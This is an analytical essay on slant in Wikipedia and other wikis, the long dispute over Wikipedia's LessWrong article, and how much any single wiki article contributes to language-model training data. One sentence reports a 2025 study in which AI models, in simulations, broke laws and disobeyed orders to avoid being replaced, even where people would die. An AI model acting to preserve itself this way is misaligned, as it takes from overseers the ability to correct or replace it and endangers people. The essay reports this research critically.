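Opposing editors don't keep an article balanced for long if one side drives the other away. In *The colonization of Wikipedia*, Morris-O'Connor, Strotmann and Zhao (2022) identified opposing camps in edit wars across many subjects on the English Wikipedia, and found that "winner-take-all" camps used biasing tactics much more than the camps they defeated. They also closely read a dispute between two senior editors over traditional medicine, and concluded that the winner had left articles throughout the topic area unbalanced.

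This is the most direct evidence here that powerful editors can slant articles. It does not show whether the tactics helped the camps win or whether camps adopted them once they were winning. Whether an edit counts as slant also depends on the choice of reference. An editor who removes claims about traditional remedies may be silencing a legitimate view, or may be applying the due weight rule to remedies that medical research doesn't support. The researchers also charge that articles routinely misrepresent scholarly work and scientific consensus, which would break Wikipedia's rules under either reading.

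### Captured wikis

On a few wikis, a small group or even one person has shaped much more than one article. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines the Croatian Wikipedia, which a group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020. The administrators filled it with far-right accounts of history and reverted or blocked editors who objected. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatian fascists ran during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp.

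The researchers interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias, to find out why the Serbian edition avoided the same fate. They identified three conditions that together made capture possible:

- The site was worth controlling. Both editions had large audiences, and nationalist stories appealed to some of their readers and editors.
- Few people could become administrators. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled offering those powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, whereas a small circle on the Croatian edition promoted its friends.
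- Personal loyalty counted for more than written rules. The Croatian edition had no procedure for removing an administrator who abused the role, and no adopted policy on blocking.

The group coordinated its positions on private channels, and some members used extra accounts to sway elections. It also controlled the posts that gave access to the technical data used to detect such accounts. According to one interviewee, one official in those posts fabricated data to protect himself. Evidence from two editions and 15 interviews is too limited to show how much each condition contributed, especially as the Serbian edition also had more editors, with about 320 active in an average month compared with 180 in the other.

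In the Russian case, a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki in June 2023 as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, with some articles changed to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million articles on the two sites and found that Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75 percent. But those articles drew about 14 percent of the Russian Wikipedia's page views, and its editors had reverted each other almost twice as often on them as on the articles that Ruwiki left alone.

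About 44 percent of Ruwiki's changes concerned territory, sanctions or terms for the war in Ukraine. Its editors reassigned occupied places to Russia, removed words such as "invasion", and often replaced links to Ukrainian government websites with Russian ones. They made 53 percent of their edits during weekday office hours, compared with 40 percent on Russian Wikipedia, which may mean many of the editors were paid. A survey of randomly chosen articles would have found almost nothing wrong, because the changes were concentrated in popular and disputed articles.

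Scots Wikipedia went wrong without any political campaign. In 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written much of the site, often in English with altered spelling. The contributor seems to have meant well. Too few fluent speakers were checking the articles to notice and fix the problem.

In all three cases, people who might have corrected the text either lacked the power or weren't there. Croatian administrators blocked their critics. Ruwiki's owners set their own rules on a separate site, where the editors who had written the original articles had no control. On Scots Wikipedia, hardly anyone objected for a long time.

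A widely read article on the English Wikipedia is worth controlling, but it does not meet the other conditions. Its main author usually can't block other editors, and the site has written procedures for reversing administrators' decisions and removing administrators. One experienced volunteer told Kharazian and colleagues that secretive groups pose little threat on such mature wikis, because it is hard to subvert the people and rules already in place.

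Obscure articles are more vulnerable to slanting. Another interviewee, who had led a project against climate change denial on Wikipedia, said that less visible English articles may have too few editors to check every addition. The main author of such an article may be able to slant it without special powers if, as on Scots Wikipedia, nobody else with the necessary knowledge is watching.

### Accuracy and omission

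Wikipedia has often done well in tests of accuracy. In 2005, the journal *Nature* compared its science articles with those in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and, according to Greenstein and Zhu, found Wikipedia about as accurate. Jirschitzka and colleagues describe a study of the German Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear plant, which editors revised rapidly after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Independent experts judged the version from eight days after the disaster to be correct and of high quality.

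Such results are reassuring about facts that specialists can check. They are weaker evidence about slant, because a reviewer looking for errors examines an article one sentence at a time. Suppose an article on AI risk has twenty sentences on what researchers think. Eighteen accurately describe those who expect a catastrophe, and two accurately describe those who don't. If published opinion were evenly divided, the article would be slanted, but the reviewer would find no errors. Reversing the numbers would create the opposite slant, also without errors.

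This kind of slant does occur. The Croatian article on Jasenovac gave historians' counts of the victims the same weight as much lower figures from people known for denying the crimes. An article can do that while correctly attributing each figure. Ruwiki's editors removed 1,412 articles from a category for people under sanctions over the conflict in Ukraine. A reader of those articles might find nothing false and still not learn about the sanctions.

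Even comparing Wikipedia's slant with *Britannica*'s requires care. Johnson and colleagues cite research on American politics that attributed the differences between the two encyclopedias to Wikipedia's much longer articles and wider range of subjects, not to its tone. A longer article has room for more views, so a raw count of criticisms would make it look more hostile than a short one. Comparing articles on the same subject helps, but subjects covered by both encyclopedias may not be typical of Wikipedia as a whole.

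### How to measure slant

Johnson and colleagues recommend that researchers explain their choice of reference, use several measures and report them all. They also warn against blaming editors for a lean that was already in the published sources. The following example shows how to distinguish a lean introduced by editors from one that came from the sources.

Suppose that readers classify each passage on AI catastrophe in a broad sample of reliable publications, and find that half the passages present it as a serious possibility. In the sources that a Wikipedia article cites, the figure is 65 percent. In the article itself, it is 70 percent. The total lean is

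70 − 50 = (65 − 50) + (70 − 65) = 20 percentage points

of which 15 come from the choice of sources and 5 from how the editors used them. If all three figures were 70 percent, the article would show no lean by this measure, however alarming it seemed. A careful researcher would repeat the calculation with other reasonable samples of publications.

Classifying passages by hand is slow, and the automatic alternatives have serious weaknesses:

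- **Phrase lists** work only for the subject for which someone built them. The list from the US Congress would be useless for AI risk, and even in articles on American politics it found nothing to score 60 percent of the time.
- **Sentiment analysis** measures how positive or negative a text sounds. A calm, accurate sentence about human extinction may score as negative because of its subject.
- **Ratings of sources** cover only part of what editors cite. In one study of 29 million citations on the English Wikipedia, researchers could match only 16.6 percent to a rating of political leaning. A publication's overall rating may also be wrong for a particular story.
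- **Classifiers** trained on edits that Wikipedians made to fix biased wording can judge tone quite well. But they can't detect a missing viewpoint, and they may mistake ordinary newspaper style for bias if researchers use them on other kinds of writing.

Language models could be used to measure slant, since they can read a whole article and its sources, but their judgments may be unreliable. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could identify edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some flagged bias too often and others too rarely, so a measured slant could depend on which model did the scoring. Most models have also trained on Wikipedia, so they may score its usual way of presenting a subject as neutral.

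People also disagree about neutrality. When the models rewrote biased passages, paid online workers considered the results more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' versions 70 percent of the time. Researchers who rely on human judges should therefore have several people score each passage independently, report how often the judges agree, and say whether the judges were experienced editors or members of the public.

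A slant score also depends on whether it covers a single article or a group of related ones. Editors often split long articles, so an article on AI catastrophe may contain little criticism because someone has moved the criticism to a separate article. Scoring only the first article would then exaggerate the slant. But a reader who sees only that article still gets an unbalanced account, so reporting scores for both the article and the group would be useful.

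None of the studies that compared large numbers of articles measured the top editor's share of the surviving text, so they can't show whether slant is connected with dominance. A better test would compare articles that are similar in subject, age, length and readership but differ in that share. It could also follow individual articles over time. If an article's distance from the reference grew after one editor became dominant and shrank after that person left, while the published sources stayed much the same, dominance would be a likely cause.

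## Who writes the wiki articles on AI risk

Wikipedia covers AI risk mainly in its articles on existential risk from AI, AI safety and AI alignment. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also has articles on three groups that helped spread concern about AI. LessWrong is a discussion site founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a carelessly designed AI could destroy humanity. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and its essays on clear thinking. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider work on AI risk one of them.

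In 2024, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains documented one editor's work on the LessWrong article almost edit by edit. Readers can judge from the text of the other articles how editors present AI risk, but they need the page histories to find out which editors are responsible.

### How to find the main authors

Anyone can measure how concentrated the authorship of these six articles is, because their edit histories are public. XTools, a free set of Wikipedia analysis tools, uses WikiWho's word-by-word attributions to list an article's leading authors. A fuller check would calculate the top editor's share and the effective number of editors for the version of each article that a particular developer copied, excluding citations and formatting code. It would also cover deletions, and repeat the calculation for one version from each year to see whether the same person remained the top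 editor.

The check should also look for accounts that contributed to all six articles. Someone who wrote 15 percent of each would not dominate any of them but might have more influence on the whole subject than the majority author of one.

Deletions matter most for the LessWrong article. TracingWoodgrains says David Gerard, a veteran Wikipedia administrator, edited it most often and added the most substance, but gives no figure for his share of the surviving text. That share would miss much of his work anyway, because much of it was removal. An editor who cuts 500 words from a 1,500-word article and adds 300 has written only 23 percent of the new version but removed a third of the old one.

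### How the existential risk article presents the subject

In 2023, the article on existential risk opened with the hypothesis that progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI) could result in human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. AGI usually means a system that at least matches people at most intellectual tasks. By late 2026, the article opened with the hypothesis that progress toward superintelligence, which would far surpass people, will lead to such a catastrophe.

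Neither version endorses the hypothesis, but the newer "will" is a much stronger claim than the older "could", and many people who worry about AI don't believe it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction, for example, fits the older wording better. The change doesn't clearly favor either side, because the newer sentence is more alarming but also easier to dismiss.

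Eight of the eleven sentences in the introduction to the late 2026 version give reasons for concern or describe people who are concerned. Two set out the subject and the debate, and one gives a sceptic's argument, Yann LeCun's point about self-preservation. This imbalance may be reasonable, since an article about an idea has to explain it. A critic who calls it slant would need to show that reliable publications on the subject give sceptics more space.

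Two of the sentences have problems that don't depend on any count. One states as fact that aligning a superintelligence with the full breadth of human values would be extremely challenging. The editors cite a textbook but don't attribute the judgment to anyone, although they attribute LeCun's view to him. Wikipedia's neutrality policy allows this only if experts hardly dispute the claim. The other sentence describes a June 2025 Anthropic study in which models sometimes broke laws and disobeyed orders to avoid being replaced, even if people died as a result. It omits that this happened in simulations and that nobody was in danger.

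Editors who think AI risk gets too much space can argue that it is a fringe theory, Wikipedia's term for an idea that departs greatly from mainstream opinion in its field. Wikipedia's rules give such ideas little room. The argument is weak now, because hundreds of AI experts and other prominent people signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and five Nobel laureates signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. The signatures show that the concern is not confined to a fringe, though they don't prove that the danger is real, and a particular scenario or forecast may still be a fringe view.

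Much of the debate about AI risk takes place on blogs and forums, which Wikipedia editors usually reject under the site's sourcing rules because nobody independent checks them. An argument that many researchers take seriously may therefore stay out of an article until a newspaper, journal or book describes it. What the article covers then depends on which arguments journalists found interesting, and this was central to the dispute over LessWrong.

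### The dispute over the LessWrong article

Gerard has been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 and had edited the site more than 200,000 times by 2024. He was also the system administrator of RationalWiki, a separate site whose volunteers criticize and mock ideas they consider irrational, and had made more than 30,000 edits there. Between 2010 and 2014, he posted more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, most of them civil and many friendly, though he came to dislike much of what he found there.

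LessWrong had no Wikipedia article of its own in those years. In March 2014, Gerard warned users who wanted one that "having a Wikipedia article is a curse." Some of them wrote a short article anyway, so its first editors were sympathetic insiders, who soon lost control of it.

That July, the magazine *Slate* published an article about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user had posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did too little to bring it about. Yudkowsky had deleted the post, which made it famous. Another administrator added a section on the basilisk to the Wikipedia article, and Gerard began editing it the next day.

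According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard then guarded the article for years. The account accuses him of tying LessWrong to the basilisk and to neoreaction, a far-right movement that wants to replace democracy with rule by a single authority, while removing favorable material. Gerard usually had a policy to point to:

| Year | What Gerard did | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Removed a large block of favorable text | An article should not read like publicity |
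| 2016 | Opposed listing the site's more common topics beside neoreaction | The topics needed reliable sources |
| 2016 | Added an essay that linked LessWrong with neoreaction | It was a further reliable source |
| 2018 | Deleted news of the site's redesign | It lacked a reliable source |

Each of these edits could be defended by itself, so the accusation rests on the pattern. Some of his other edits are harder to defend. In 2015, he fought an edit war to keep a statement implying that LessWrong had banned discussion of the basilisk for five years. He lost, waited six months and put the statement back. He also added a survey in which fewer than 2 percent of LessWrong's members called themselves neoreactionaries, then deleted it after questioning its reliability several times. The article's coverage of neoreaction grew from a single sentence to its own section.

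#### The claim of circular sourcing

Circular sourcing happens when a claim passes from a wiki into outside publications, which the wiki then cites as support. TracingWoodgrains reconstructs the path of the neoreaction claim as follows:

1. From 2014, Gerard developed RationalWiki's article on neoreaction and added references to LessWrong. He also edited its article on the basilisk hundreds of times.
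2. His friend Elizabeth Sandifer wrote a book, *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, which discusses Yudkowsky alongside neoreactionary writers. Gerard said in May 2016 that he had spent six months helping with its research, editing and publicity. Sandifer thanks him in the book for pointing out sources, and cites the RationalWiki article on the basilisk.
3. Adam Riggio, whom TracingWoodgrains describes as another friend in the same circle, published an essay about the book.
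4. Gerard cited the essay in the Wikipedia article on LessWrong.

The evidence for this path is good because Gerard described his own part in the book and the book's acknowledgments confirm it. The material began on one wiki and ended up on another, so the sourcing was not quite circular, but the effect was similar. A reader who checked the citation would have found a source that looked independent, even though the editor citing it had helped produce the book behind it.

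The case is weaker for the newspapers. Gerard also cited articles in *Breitbart* and the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that connected LessWrong with neoreaction. TracingWoodgrains guesses that both took the idea from pages Gerard had written. The German paper replied that its notes no longer existed. At least one source, the technology news site *TechCrunch*, had no such connection to Gerard. It had accurately reported that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong and similar sites, which gave the claim some independent support, but only enough for a passing mention.

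Something similar happened with the *New York Times*, which published an article in February 2021 about Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander Siskind, one of the best-known rationalist writers. Gerard wrote afterward that he had sent the reporter a lot of material and could see traces of it in the article. On Wikipedia, he defended the use of the article and dismissed a list of published replies to it because none came from a source he considered reliable. An editor who has supplied a newspaper with material is poorly placed to judge how much weight its article deserves, even though talking to reporters breaks no Wikipedia rule and the newspaper can check what it is told.

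Circular sourcing also makes slant harder to measure. A critic might check the LessWrong article for slant by comparing it with press coverage of the site. If the article's main editor had influenced that coverage, a match would be weak evidence that the article is neutral, because the coverage would have the same slant.

#### Gerard's case

Gerard argued that Wikipedia should follow what reliable sources cover, and that if they ignore something, "the real world didn't care." On this view, it hardly matters how many LessWrong members were neoreactionaries. He maintained that neoreaction was one of the two things the site was famous for in the wider world. If most of the coverage was about the basilisk and neoreaction, an article that stressed them gave them due weight, and one that described the site as its members saw it would have been an advertisement.

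This is a serious argument, and it follows from Wikipedia's own rules. The same article could be badly slanted measured against the membership survey but balanced against the press coverage. But Gerard's edits did not always fit the argument. He added the survey himself, which he should not have done if it was too weak a source to cite.

When LessWrong users complained in 2017 that Gerard's sources referred back to him, he replied that this made him an expert on the subject. He also rejected the charge that he was as partisan as the people he opposed, saying that campaigning for a fringe movement is not equivalent to declining to campaign for it. He is right in principle, since a biologist who removes creationism from an article on evolution is not partisan in the way a creationist is. But the argument only works if the movement is fringe. In one dispute, Gerard told other editors that effective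 altruism was fringe because it kept rating donations to avert Roko's basilisk as highly valuable. Effective altruists do fund work to reduce AI risk, but not because of the basilisk.

He also asked his critics to point to specific Wikipedia edits that showed a conflict of interest. This was a demanding test, because much of the evidence against him came from what he had written elsewhere.

#### How far to trust the account

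TracingWoodgrains discloses having strong opinions and valuing the communities that Gerard criticizes. Most of the edits the article describes are public and can be checked, but the motives it gives for them are interpretation. A hostile writer can also choose from 200,000 edits, and a different selection might give a different impression. Gerard declined to comment for the article, saying it would not be a productive use of his time.

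One reader praised the work but thought it understated LessWrong's links with neoreaction. The reader pointed to a recent party that Curtis Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, held after a conference that attracted many rationalists. The party might justify a mention in a current version of the article, but it can't show that the emphasis was right in 2016.

#### What Wikipedia decided

In 2019, an editor deleted the section on neoreaction, arguing that its sources had taken their claims from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki, and that Gerard was the only person on the talk page who still defended it. Gerard took the matter to a noticeboard for disputes about fringe theories and asked for proof, and the section stayed.

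Two years later, the dispute over Siskind went differently. Wikipedia advises editors not to edit the biography of anyone with whom they have a significant conflict. Several experienced editors still opposed banning Gerard, one of them because sanctions are supposed to prevent harm rather than punish. A previously uninvolved administrator argued that Gerard had an obvious conflict of interest, citing his comments about Siskind and his help with the newspaper article. Wikipedia's editing restrictions page lists a topic ban, dated March 7, 2021, on "editing content related to Scott Siskind, broadly construed." The ban has no end date, and the page still listed it in May 2024.

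The entry doesn't mention LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban also ended Gerard's work on that article, which is plausible because Siskind was one of the site's most prominent writers. But the decision was about Gerard's conflict with Siskind, and it did not settle whether the LessWrong article was slanted or its sources were circular.

This supports part of what Kharazian and colleagues heard about large, mature wikis. English Wikipedia had rules that could restrain a powerful editor, and its volunteers eventually used them. But they acted almost seven years after his first edits to the LessWrong article, and only after a biography of a living person had drawn wide attention.

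The article has since changed. By 2025, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, considered it fairly reasonable, though still not great. He said TracingWoodgrains' work had led people to fix several articles. Copies made before those fixes would still have the old text.

### Editing by people who take AI risk seriously

Sympathetic editors also have influence, and some have tried to recruit more. *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform* urged LessWrong readers to work on Wikipedia's articles about decision theory and rational choice, which it called a mess. It argued that no other place offers so many readers with so few obstacles, and that a typical Wikipedia article gets more views in a day than most people's LessWrong posts ever will. The claim about views is exaggerated, because many Wikipedia articles have few readers, but it is fair for popular ones.

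Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have similarly argued, in the movement's usual terms, that editing is important because many people read Wikipedia, tractable because anyone can do it, and neglected because few experts do. This is an argument for improving articles, and better articles on decision theory would help everyone. But the more an editor values Wikipedia as a way to influence opinion, the harder it may be for them to write against their own side when the sources require it.

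In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor advised against creating wiki articles about particular organizations or projects, because a journalist's careless remark could stay in such an article for years, whereas an organization controls its own website. Gerard had given LessWrong much the same warning in 2014. The 2025 contributor favored new articles on subjects that are uncontroversial but confusing to beginners, such as one on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs.

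Even that article drew an objection that people involved in the field had a conflict of interest. By mid-August 2025, Gerard had also used a Wikipedia talk page to draw attention to the LessWrong discussion. The objection has some force if researchers promote their own papers or their employers' work. It is much weaker if they only explain the subject, because Wikipedia allows experts to write about their fields and few other people could write such an article. It would be useful to check whether the article cites its editors' own groups more often than independent reviews of the field do.

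#### The rationalist community article

A sharper dispute arose in 2025 over the article on the rationalist community. Habryka publicly asked for "a reasonable Wikipedia editor" to rewrite it, saying a conflict of interest kept him from doing it himself. He objected, for instance, to a sentence linking the movement to Silicon Valley's faith in the power of capitalists and technocrats to create wealth for everyone.

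In a sentence about AI risk, another LessWrong user had earlier toned down the claim that rationalists believe only a few people, themselves included, can reduce the chance of human extinction. The user thought the claim made the community look pompous. In the same discussion, someone remarked that only a small number of people may indeed have the skills to work on AI alignment. The original sentence may therefore have been unkind but partly true, and the edit improved the tone but lost some information.

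The same discussion included an example of how an article can be slanted without being inaccurate. The Zizians are a small group that broke away from the rationalist community, and some of their members are suspected of involvement in killings. Wikipedia's article on them began by calling them a group of rationalists with anarchist and vegan beliefs. One participant pointed out that an editor could just as truthfully have called them anarchist vegans who met in the rationalist community. The choice between these descriptions can affect which movement readers blame.

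Some editors treated Habryka's request as canvassing, which means alerting people to a discussion to influence its outcome. According to one participant, opponents used this as a reason to undo recent improvements to the article. Habryka replied that he had not told anyone what the article should say. He conceded that someone might accuse him of recruiting a friendly audience, but thought the argument weak. The argument seems stronger than he allowed, since he had called several sentences inane to readers who mostly agreed. But errors often get noticed through public criticism, which had worked for the LessWrong article.

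Wikipedia enforces this rule even against famous people. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, which summarizes a June 2026 report by 404 Media, describes how editors banned Sanger indefinitely for calling on his followers to influence Wikipedia's content. They said he had ignored an earlier warning. Sanger says the ban proves that Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity. The rule makes it risky for either side in the AI debate to organize openly, but it does little about an editor who works alone or a group that organizes in private.

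### Wikis with only a few authors

On specialist wikis, a few people commonly write most of the text, and the site's owners often have a position on AI risk.

LessWrong has its own wiki, which members write and staff oversee. Most contributors belong to a community that takes AI risk seriously, but the wiki also includes criticism of that community. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* reports derision from people who think the community overstates the danger of AI, and even lists an AI takeover among the community's "fringe" ideas. However, the passage does not explain the critics' reasons. In 2025, LessWrong also took in the contents of Arbital, an older site for which Yudkowsky had written most of the pages on AI alignment, so these pages are close to a single author's textbook in wiki form.

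The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki began in a similar way. Pablo Stafforini, a researcher, led the work and wrote a large share of the early articles. Other members could edit them. The wiki's articles on AI describe AI risk as an important problem, as the movement does.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs a wiki that its own researchers write. The group has published arguments both for and against the view that AI poses an existential risk, so a small set of authors need not present only one side. Wikipedia's article on existential risk cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers and reports that most of them expected AGI by 2040. AI Impacts' own summary gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The two dates may refer to different milestones, but anyone who read only the Wikipedia article would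 think the researchers expected faster progress than the survey's main result suggests.

RationalWiki's volunteers openly lean the other way. They have mocked both the idea of an AI takeover and the people who worry about it. In 2014, Gerard created the site's article on effective altruism, which portrayed the movement as rich libertarians congratulating each other on their virtue. When two supporters of the movement tried to add its point of view, Gerard reverted one and another user reverted the other. The reverts were to be expected on a site whose purpose is to criticize.

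RationalWiki's article on LessWrong is a rare example of an article whose main author changed his mind about its subject. TracingWoodgrains describes Gerard as its primary editor and says the article was affectionate in many places while he was on good terms with LessWrong. By 2014, Yudkowsky was complaining that RationalWiki hated LessWrong. This fits the idea that a dominant editor's opinions determine an article's slant, but LessWrong's public reputation was changing in the same years, which could also explain the shift. A researcher could use the page history to date the change in tone and check who was editing the article at the time.

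Machine-written wikis have no human authors to count. The AI company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with more than 800,000 articles written by its model, Grok. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk, also uses a language model to write its pages. WikiWho would be of little use on such sites, because it would credit nearly everything to one author. It is more useful to know which model the owner chose, what instructions the model received and which sources it used.

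xAI controls Grokipedia and also develops AI, so it has an interest in how the site's article on the dangers of AI turns out. It is not obvious which way that interest would push the article, because an AI company might gain from either playing down the risks or stressing how powerful its products could become. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI training. Some of Grokipedia's early articles copied Wikipedia almost word for word, and an audit could still trace those passages to the Wikipedia volunteers who wrote them.

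## How wiki text enters training data

Developers train language models on a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date, not on the live site. They reduce each page to plain text and mix the Wikipedia text with other writing, often hundreds or thousands of times as much. A slanted sentence can affect a model only if it survives these steps, which also remove much of what a human reader could use to judge it.

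### From the live page to a training batch

Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers published its training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe how they prepared the English Wikipedia:

1. They started with Wikipedia's pages as they stood in March 2023. Copies like this usually come from a dump, a file that holds the text of every page on one date.
2. A program called WikiExtractor removed the formatting codes and left plain text.
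3. They dropped every page of 25 words or fewer, to get rid of templates and pages that the software had failed to read.
4. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures of Wikipedia, web pages, academic papers and code, then used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of tests.
5. The training program cut the text into sequences of 8,192 tokens. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it processed about 4 million tokens in each batch.

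They also removed duplicates from their web pages, which affects copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The tests in the fourth step covered mathematics, code and general knowledge, so the mixture reflects how much Wikipedia helps with those skills, regardless of what its articles say about contested subjects.

A 10,000-token article fills a little more than one training sequence. Even if the whole article fell into the same batch, it would make up only 0.25% of the text used for that update to the model's parameters.

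The date of a Wikipedia copy limits what a model can learn from it about AI risk. Olmo 3's copy predates the May 2023 statement on extinction risk by two months, but the model could still learn about the statement from the web pages in its training data, which run to December 2024.

Old copies can also stay in use for years. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists Wikipedia text from the same public collection, Dolma. So does *SwaFlow*, which appeared in November 2026. A sentence that editors deleted in April 2023 was therefore still available for training more than three years later. The text also lacks every correction made since March 2023, so these models could learn those corrections only from other sources.

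A dump also captures articles at an arbitrary moment in an edit war. Suppose one camp keeps adding a disputed sentence and the other keeps removing it, so that it is on the page for 30 percent of the year. A reader who visits at a random time has a 30 percent chance of seeing it, but a dump either contains the sentence or doesn't, and every developer who uses that dump gets the same result.

### What the plain text leaves out

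On the live site, readers can look up who wrote a sentence, check its source and see whether other editors object to it. Most of this information is lost before training. Editors' names are in the page history, which developers normally leave out. Their arguments are on talk pages, but most known training sets contain only articles. Footnotes and dispute notices are in the article itself, but extraction programs often remove the markup that produces them.

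Suppose an article says "Most researchers expect AI to escape human control." The footnote cites a single blog post, and another editor has tagged the claim as disputed. If the program that extracts the article's text removes the footnote and the tag, the claim appears in the training data in the same form as an undisputed statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France."

When a program removes citations from an article, attributions written into the sentences remain. In the article on existential risk, Yann LeCun's name would stay with his argument, but the claim that aligning a superintelligence would be extremely challenging would lose its footnote and appear without a source. Removing citations can therefore slant an article, even if the program treats every footnote the same way.

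Some developers keep more of the wiki text than others. *Wikipedia's political bias*, a research roundup by Clayoquot and Bayer in the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper, describes two collections of openly licensed text from 2025. The Common Pile includes talk pages, so a model trained on it can learn how editors argue. But the talk page and the article are separate documents, and nothing links an objection to the sentence it concerns. Common Corpus uses copies of the finished web pages, which contain all the text that readers see, so warning notices could survive unless a later filter removes them.

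Other developers change the wording. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company Nvidia, describes using a language model to revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting. The developers also removed the references, notes and external links sections. A rewrite could drop an attribution or turn "could" into "will", and the result would no longer be any editor's exact words.

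A model may still learn that a claim is disputed if other documents in the corpus dispute it. The lost warnings therefore matter most on subjects that few other people have written about.

### Wikipedia's share of the corpus

Developers describe Wikipedia's place in a corpus with two numbers that are easy to confuse. Its weight usually means its share of the text on which the model trains. The number of epochs, or passes, is how many times the model trains on each page. If source i has nᵢ tokens and the developer makes eᵢ passes over it, then

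shareᵢ = nᵢeᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼeⱼ

where the sum covers all the sources. This share already includes the repetition, so multiplying it by the number of passes counts the repetition twice.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that Wikipedia made up 3 percent of the training text and that the model went through it 3.4 times. The 3 percent already includes this repetition. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, and 3 percent of that is 9 billion, or roughly three passes through Wikipedia's approximately 3 billion tokens. Rounding explains the small difference from 3.4. Multiplying 3 percent by 3.4 would count the repetition twice and wrongly put Wikipedia's share at a tenth. The figures for The Pile, a public dataset from 2020, and for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA also include repetition.

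According to Clayoquot and Bayer, Wikipedia and its sister projects made up 3.1 percent of the Common Pile's filtered text before repetition, and the developers repeated them six times. Their share of the training text was 8.6 percent, not six times 3.1 percent (almost 19 percent), because the developers also repeated most of the other sources six times.

In *SwaFlow*, Wikipedia has a weight of 0.04 percent and is used for 0.301 epochs, so a run of 2 trillion tokens covers less than a third of the Wikipedia text.

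*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of how wiki text enters training data. Its model, Soofi S, was trained in several stages. The data pool for the first and longest stage held 23 trillion tokens. It included 10 billion tokens of English Wikipedia repeated five times, for a total of 50 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the pool. The run used only about 20 trillion tokens of the pool, so the model saw each article about 4.3 times on average, while Wikipedia's share stayed the same.

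Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of small corpora. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian model whose corpus of 20.1 billion tokens is 3.1 percent Portuguese Wikipedia. The model trained on the whole corpus about twice, so each source's share stayed the same.

The last column of the table gives the share of the training text that a single 10,000-token article would have had, in billionths.

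| Model or corpus | Wikipedia's share | Passes | Share of one 10,000-token article (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 | 113 |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | 3 | about 90 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5%, in 20 languages | 2.45 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 0.09%, with Wikibooks | 1 | 2.6 |
| Common Pile (2025) | 8.6%, with sister projects | 6 | 60 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining (2025) | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | 0.7 | 1.1 |
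| Soofi S, first stage (2026) | 0.2% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Manacá-1B (2026) | 3.1% | 2 | 500 |

An article's direct share of the training data was about 50 times smaller in Soofi S than in GPT-3, and about 100 times smaller in Olmo 3, because the corpora had grown far more than Wikipedia had. The exceptions are the Common Pile, because it admits only openly licensed or public-domain text, and Manacá-1B, because it is small.

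*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) states that most of the major corpora give Wikipedia extra weight. This was true of GPT-3 but hardly applies to Olmo 3's pretraining data. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent of both the text Olmo 3's developers collected and the text they used, whereas the developers tripled the amount of code between those two stages. Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million encyclopedia and textbook pages contributed any text, so a given article had roughly a one in three chance of being left out of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues reason that a small but valuable source may have little effect in pretraining and is better kept for a later stage.

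Claims about Wikipedia's importance can also be exaggerated. In 2023, a senior Wikimedia Foundation executive wrote that Wikipedia is almost always the largest source in a model's training data. Clayoquot and Bayer point out that the study the executive cited ranked Wikipedia second, with 0.19 percent of the tokens.

All of these figures come from unusually open projects. Droste and colleagues note that most developers who release a model's parameters disclose little about its training data beyond the total number of tokens. No one outside the leading commercial companies can fill in a row for those companies' newest models.

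### The arithmetic for one article

Consider a developer who makes three passes over a 10,000-token article in a run of 15 trillion tokens. The article's share is

3 × 10,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.000000002

or two billionths. Someone who wrote 60 percent of the article would account for 1.2 billionths.

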